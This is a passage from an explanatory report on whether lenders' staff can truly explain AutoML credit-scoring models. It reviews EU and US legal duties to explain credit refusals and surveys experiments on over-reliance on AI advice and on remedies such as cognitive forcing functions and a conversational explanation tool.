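The right to an explanation in Article 86 may have applied since August 2, 2026, because the preamble does not list it among the postponed sections. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. If an applicant invoked the right today, the lender would probably argue that it does not apply yet.

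The AI literacy duty applies now, but the European Union has weakened it, partly because it burdened smaller companies. Article 4 originally required firms to do their best to ensure that their employees had sufficient AI literacy. Now firms must support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A lender could presumably comply by running a suitable course, even if the officer still couldn't explain any refusal afterward.

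Articles 14 and 26 come closer to requiring accurate explanations, since they mention correct interpretation and competence. But Article 14 concerns what the system enables people to do. If the tool offers an accurate SHAP chart with proper instructions and the officer still subtracts a bar from the output, the design may comply even though her conclusion is wrong. Knowing about over-reliance is also a weak safeguard, since the business users in Virk and Liu's study missed many mistakes despite repeated warnings.

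### What a refused applicant can demand under the GDPR

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. This right may not apply if the officer weighs each application herself. But in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. This happens when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to offer someone a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. An officer who accepts nearly every output might bring her lender under the same rule, though that case concerned a score from a separate company.

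In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score she received suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

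The Vienna court's expert thought the agency should disclose its formula, the customer's value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU instead held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from explaining. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

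By this standard, the lender couldn't just give its applicant the 433 numbers of a neural network. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the lender used the scoring formula, the officer could tell the applicant that he would have been approved with one missed payment instead of two.

Such a statement may be enough for the applicant to challenge one decision, but the officer needs a broader understanding because she has to answer every applicant.

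The requirement to describe what was "actually applied" also makes the explanation gap a legal risk. If the officer blames the applicant's short time in the job but the decision tree refused him for another reason, she has not described the principles applied to him, even if she is sincere. He would struggle to find this out. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let the customer verify its accuracy, and the CJEU's answer includes no such requirement.

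### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to be told the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons, so it can't just tell an applicant that their score was too low. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice could therefore list "length of employment" without stating how long would have been enough.

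The commentary accepts several ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and list the factors on which he fell furthest behind. Suppose applicants have on average missed 0.5 payments, been in the same job for eight years and paid €600 a month on debts. Under the officer's scoring formula, this applicant is behind by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points for missed payments, 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for time in the job and 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3 for debts, so the lender can truthfully give "length of employment" as the second reason. That reason would be false if the decision tree had refused him, because the tree never tests it. A forest or a neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender would need an attribution method to produce the list and would have to make the choices that method involves.

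The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued two circulars on complex models. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains the first, which warned that lenders may violate the act if they use a model so complex that they can't state why it refused someone. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the official sample form if the listed reasons were not the real ones. The list includes "length of employment", which an officer who misunderstands her model could easily tick. Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) objected that the second circular conflicted with existing law and that the CFPB wrote it without public input.

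The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. They were among 67 documents withdrawn during a review, and the decision was "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The withdrawal did not repeal the act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. But it removed the CFPB's clearest statement that complexity is no excuse, a principle that the CJEU had made part of EU law less than three months earlier.

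### Whether a written policy produces usable explanations

All of these rules assume that someone at the lender can explain a model's output in a way an ordinary person can follow. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written policy helps people write such explanations. The 194 participants were graduate students taking a course in software engineering and machine learning, and most had worked or interned in one of these fields. Each had about eight hours to write explanations for an imaginary device that uses a photograph of the eye to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They had to explain the device in general and a single diagnosis.

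In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy. Some versions contained only a sentence adapted from a White House document, while others added a detailed list of requirements. Some said the policy's purpose was to help people work with the AI, some said it was to preserve people's dignity, and some gave no purpose. These differences had little effect on what the students wrote. Many claimed to have followed the policy when they clearly had not, although they often admitted that they didn't know how to write in plain language.

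In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement but stayed low for some. Only 20% reported which personal data the device had used for the diagnosis, which the CJEU expects an explanation to make clear. Fewer than half gave people a way to report misuse or harm.

Across both experiments, the researchers judged that people without machine learning expertise would probably be unable to understand 88% of the solutions. Grading made little difference to explanations of a single diagnosis, where the share was 87.7% in the first experiment and 85.7% in the second. Almost half of these explanations highlighted parts of the eye image with no description of what the highlighted areas meant, and others used terms like "confusion matrix". Only four explanations of a diagnosis met the eighth-grade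 reading level that the policy asked for.

No patients or nurses tested the explanations, so the 88% reflects only the researchers' judgment, though they had interviewed patients and medical professionals beforehand. The second experiment also changed more than the grading, because it told students whom to write for, while the first let them choose. The students had little training in explaining models to the public and no access to medical experts. A company can hire people with both kinds of expertise, but a small lender may not, and its low-code user has even less training than the students. She might use less jargon, but she could still paste in a chart from the tool without explaining it.

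One of the better solutions included a summary that named the disease, described its effect on the eye and urged the patient to see a specialist, but didn't explain why the model detected the disease. The clinicians Nahar and colleagues spoke to wanted even less detail than the better solutions gave. A patient may only need to know what to do next, but an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know the reasons for the model's output. A letter could leave out those reasons and still satisfy a rule that requires only clear language.

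### Supplying information without testing understanding

None of these rules requires the lender to test whether its officer can explain the model. In the United States, software could choose the reasons and print them in a letter, and the letter could be correct even if nobody at the lender understood the model. The officer might then give the applicant a different, false reason on the phone. Under the GDPR, a court examines the explanation the company gave, not what its employees know.

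This approach is practical because a judge can read a letter years later but can't easily reconstruct what an officer understood when she refused a loan. Rules about the content of explanations also protect applicants from lenders whose employees understand the model but prefer not to discuss it. However, lenders can comply without finding out whether their officers have an explanation gap.

Article 26 could eventually require more, because it concerns the competence of the people who oversee the system. A lender might try to prove an officer's competence with a training certificate, or by having her predict the model's output for 20 new applicants and recording how many she gets right. The article doesn't specify which kind of evidence is enough.

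## What brings confidence closer to understanding

A lender could test how well its officer understands the model by asking her to predict its output for 20 applicants. The exercise might also change how well she thinks she understands it. A remedy for the explanation gap can make her explanations more accurate or make her less sure of the wrong ones, without necessarily doing both. An officer who starts to doubt everything she knows about the model will make fewer false claims, but she still can't tell an applicant why he was refused. If she learns something from a new chart and her confidence rises by the same amount, the gap doesn't shrink.

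Many experiments record only whether people follow an AI's wrong answers, which measures neither result directly. All the experiments in this section also gave people a finished system.

### Explaining or predicting before rating

Chromik's online participants, who worked alone, rated their own understanding lower only when they saw their test results. A low-code user usually works alone too, so a tool that has her explain the model or predict its outputs should also show her the right answers.

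This remedy therefore seems to reduce unfounded confidence, but it may also reduce justified confidence. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, people who explained one device became less sure about other devices. There is less evidence that the remedy makes people's explanations more accurate, because Chromik's team tested each person only once.

Tools can also ask users to reflect without testing them, though reflection alone gives users nothing to check their impressions against. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection alongside explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in a diabetes prediction task. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, asking people to reflect on their own confidence did not make them significantly better at judging when to follow the AI, and people who answered reflective questions still tended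 to follow it when it was wrong.

### Choosing a simpler model

A simpler model leaves less to explain. Slack's participants could correctly predict how a change would affect the output far more often for a small decision tree than for a neural network, but Bell's participants did no better with a tree than with a forest. A simpler model therefore probably helps users explain results accurately most when an applicant asks what would have changed the result. It may not reduce unfounded confidence, because people also read too much into simple models.

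Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested what people can learn from a readable model. The model predicted hourly bicycle rentals and showed a separate curve for each input. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, so some curves were implausible, such as one showing demand rising in strong wind. After 16 practice cases with feedback, 42 people with decision-making jobs predicted rentals for new cases. They were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model.

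They also correctly answered 48% of the questions about the model's behavior and 33% of those about where it went wrong. Each question had five or six options, and correcting for guessing lowers these scores to about 35% and 20%. People can evidently improve on a readable model's predictions while understanding a modest part of it. Everyone used the same kind of model, so the experiment can't show whether a complex one would have been harder to understand.

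An AutoML tool could show users what they would lose by choosing a simpler model. Suppose again that a forest has 89% accuracy and a tree has 85%, this time on the officer's 200 validation rows. The tool would compare their predictions row by row.

| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Forest right** | 162 | 16 |
| **Forest wrong** | 8 | 14 |

The choice between the two models depends on the 24 applicants for whom only one model was right, a group that split 16 to 8. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The tool could tell the user: "The tree made 4 more mistakes per 100 applicants. The true difference could be from 1 fewer to 9 more." It could also list the 24 applicants and separate wrong approvals from wrong refusals, since these harm the lender and the applicants in different ways. Beside each accuracy figure,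 it could show what explaining a decision involves, such as "at most 4 tests per applicant" or "the votes of 300 trees".

This display could be misused. With only 200 rows, almost any difference looks like chance, so a lender that picks the simplest model that isn't clearly worse would choose the tree even if the tree really made 40 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. Before seeing the results, the lender should decide how many extra mistakes it would accept.

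### Telling users where the model is weak

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, built a display that warns users about the kinds of cases a model gets wrong. They trained a random forest to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, and it was right 80% of the time. They then trained a decision tree on the same people to predict whether the forest would be right about each of them. The tree sorted similar people into groups, and the display showed how often the forest was right about each group, for example "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

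The researchers recruited 272 people, who each judged 40 cases and learned after every one whether they had been right. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40.

| What people saw | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

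Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. By design, the display gave a useful warning for four of the eight wrong predictions and a falsely reassuring figure for the other four. People relied on the figures in both cases. When the figure for similar people was low, the odds that people followed the wrong prediction were about 45% lower than among people who saw only the prediction. When it was high, the odds were about 88% higher. The AI's own confidence score had the same two effects, and neither display was significantly better than the other.

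Participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they knew how the AI made its suggestions, and the display did not significantly change their ratings. Behzad and colleagues did not test explanation accuracy. Their results therefore support using such warnings to improve decisions, but not yet to close the explanation gap.

A small lender would also struggle to copy the method. Behzad's team had records of almost 200,000 people, whereas the model makes only about 26 mistakes on the officer's 200 test rows, too few to sort reliably into groups. Her tool could instead let her name a group and then show how many predictions were correct, such as "right for 10 of 20 applicants with less than a year in their job".

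### A percentage or a fluent explanation

A tool can also warn its user by showing, as a percentage, the probability the model assigns to each answer. In three experiments with university students, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared such percentages with fluent explanations written by a language model.

In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation, either as written text or as a heatmap of the image. They could revise their answer each time.

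| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, and the explanation then made them more confident but not more accurate.

In the second experiment, 100 students were split into five groups and given similar puzzles. Four of the groups had help from an AI, which was right about six puzzles in ten. When it was wrong, students who read a written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw percentages. This is at most a hint that percentages work better, because the difference in error recovery among the four AI groups was not statistically significant (p = .055). The written explanations and the percentages also came from different AI models, and each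 group had its own selection of puzzles.

In the third experiment, explanations helped more than percentages. Eighty students answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Those who read its explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 47.0% for those who saw percentages. They also recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 35.0%. Cohen and colleagues note that ChatGPT often gave very high percentages for wrong answers, so the percentages were a poor warning of errors.

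The explanations may have helped because a reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. A loan applicant's table doesn't show whether he will repay or how the model weighed his income, so an officer reading a fluent paragraph about his refusal has much less to check it against. The percentage her tool shows may also be unreliable. The tool could check this by comparing past scores with results, for example by counting how many applicants with scores near 65% defaulted.

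### Correcting a misreading in conversation

A chatbot can tell users when they have read too much into a chart. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) built one after interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. Several of them saw that an input had lowered an applicant's score and assumed that raising the input would raise the score, though the chart did not show this. Seeing three kinds of chart together rarely corrected such mistakes, and some people took a second chart as confirming their misreading of the first. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with a suitable chart also left many misreadings uncorrected.

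The Explanation Navigator has a written record of what each kind of chart is for, how the software produces it and what users can't conclude from it. When a user asks a question that the current chart can't answer, its chatbot explains why, then shows her a chart that can.

The researchers tested this on 316 people, using a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Each person saw either SHAP bars or plots of how one applicant's score would change with a single input. One group saw only the chart and a short note about it. A second group also had a chatbot that explained the chart's limits but offered no other chart. The third had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions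 was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Chart only | Chatbot that explains limits | Full Navigator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP bars: correct when the chart gave the answer | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| SHAP bars: recognized that the chart could not tell them | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| Single-input plots: recognized that the chart could not tell them | 16% | 34% | 61% |
| Average time for the whole study | 10.1 minutes | 15.7 minutes | 16.2 minutes |

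This is the strongest evidence here that a remedy can improve what people know. People with the Navigator scored higher on the questions the chart could answer, which wouldn't have happened if they were simply answering "cannot tell" more often. But the questions concerned what a chart can show, which is only part of being able to explain a prediction.

People's comprehension rose with the Navigator, but they did not find the charts significantly easier to understand. This would be consistent with a smaller gap between confidence and understanding. But ease is only a rough substitute for perceived understanding, and Xuan and colleagues did not ask people how sure they were of their answers. With SHAP bars, people whose chatbot explained only the limits rated the chart as less detailed than people who had no chatbot did, so they had apparently noticed that something was missing.

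Part of the improvement may come from the instructions. The researchers told people with a chatbot to look for what the chart could and could not show, and suggested questions about its limits. Everyone learned that the quiz would ask whether the chart gave enough information, but only the chatbot groups practiced looking for gaps. The chatbot also makes mistakes. It chose the right tool for 83 of 100 sampled questions.

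Conversation without this kind of correction has been less effective in studies. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications with the help of an AI and either a dashboard of explanations or a chatbot. The chatbot improved understanding and trust to a limited extent, but people relied too much on the AI with either tool, and more so when the chatbot was based on a large language model. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. Kruschel's team found no difference in performance between people who could question a chatbot and people who had a written list of questions and answers, although few in either group used the help much.

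### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. They tested three designs, called cognitive forcing functions. The first had people make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, the second made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third required them to click a button to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

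| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with a forcing design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people better at catching the AI's errors, but still much worse than people who had no AI. The overall score rose by only one point. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised it by nearly five, so people probably also rejected some good suggestions.

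The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting or clicking. Only people who enjoy demanding thinking became significantly better at choosing the best replacement when the AI was wrong.

Later studies raise some doubt about how much it helps to judge first. Everyone in He's study judged each loan before seeing the AI's advice, and overreliance was still clear. Since nobody skipped that step, it may have reduced overreliance without eliminating it. In the apartment-price experiments, by contrast, seeing the model's weights made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, but not when they wrote down their own estimate first.

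None of this shows that answering first makes explanations more accurate. To test what the officer knows about the model, the tool would have to ask her what the model will output and why, not whether the applicant will repay.

### Time, irritation and lost trust

Some of these remedies take extra time only once. The Navigator's users needed about six more minutes, which is little for someone who will use a model for a year. A 30-second wait would recur with every applicant, so an officer with 100 applicants would spend 50 minutes waiting.

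People also dislike being made to think. Participants in the 2021 experiment found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations, and the people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. Vendors have little reason to be the first to add such steps, because they may lose customers to competitors that don't.

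Less trust can also mean worse decisions. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants overrode advice they knew to be 85% accurate and gave their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. They did this out of concern for their image, not because of a remedy for overconfidence. Still, a remedy that only made an officer distrust her model could harm her decisions in the same way.

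The effects may also fade. The Navigator's users took their quiz right after talking to the chatbot, and Kruschel's participants took theirs in the same session as their practice. An officer may forget a chart's limits within a month. Someone who has to enter her own answer 100 times a day may start typing anything just to see the model's answer. Retraining the model can also make what users learned about it out of date.

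### A check before deployment

A low-code tool could combine several of these ideas in a short test that the user takes before the model goes live. The version below is an untested illustration, and its numbers are judgment calls.

1. **Predict the output.** The officer sees 20 past applicants whom the model did not train on and predicts "approve" or "refuse" for each. As in the earlier 20-case tests, there are five each of correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct refusals and wrong refusals, and the tool tells her so.
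2. **Predict the effect of a change.** She sees 20 more applicants with the model's output for each, and one fact changes. She says whether the output changes too. It does in ten cases. Some of the other changes affect inputs that the model never uses or that matter only in combination with another.
3. **State a chance of being right.** She gives every answer a probability from 50% to 100%.
4. **See the results.** The tool shows her the right answers, her score and her overconfidence, and for each mistake it states what she could not have known from the chart.

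To pass, she must answer at least 15 questions correctly in each part, and the average chance she gives of being right must not exceed her share of correct answers by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows how well the first requirement separates people.

| Share of such questions the person can answer correctly | Chance of passing one part | Chance of passing both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | less than 0.1% |
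| 70% | 42% | 17% |
| 85% | 93% | 87% |

Suppose one officer gets 34 of the 40 right and, on average, puts her chance of being right at 88%. Her overconfidence is three points, so she passes if she got at least 15 right in each part. Another gets 31 right but puts her average chance at 95%. She has enough correct answers, but she fails because her overconfidence is more than 17 points. She knows a fair amount about the model but would still confidently give too many applicants a wrong reason.

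The lender could still use the model if the user failed the test, since an accurate model can be useful to someone who can't explain it. The tool could offer her a simpler model, take her through the charts she misread, or advise the lender to have somebody else check the reasons it gives to applicants. The test wouldn't measure whether the model is accurate or fair, but the lender could keep a pass as evidence of the user's competence under the AI Act.

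If the officer's 200 test rows contain 16 wrong approvals and ten wrong refusals, she could take the test only twice before cases repeated. The tool would also have to keep these rows out of any final retraining, because a forest that has trained on them may no longer make the same mistakes. At 30 seconds an answer, each attempt would take 20 minutes, and she would have to take the test again whenever the lender retrained the model.

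Researchers could test the check by randomly assigning it to half of a group of low-code users. A month later, everyone would explain ten of their own model's predictions and state how sure they were of each explanation. If those who took the check explained more predictions correctly than the others, they learned something from it. If they were only less sure, the check made them more cautious, but their applicants would still get the wrong reasons.
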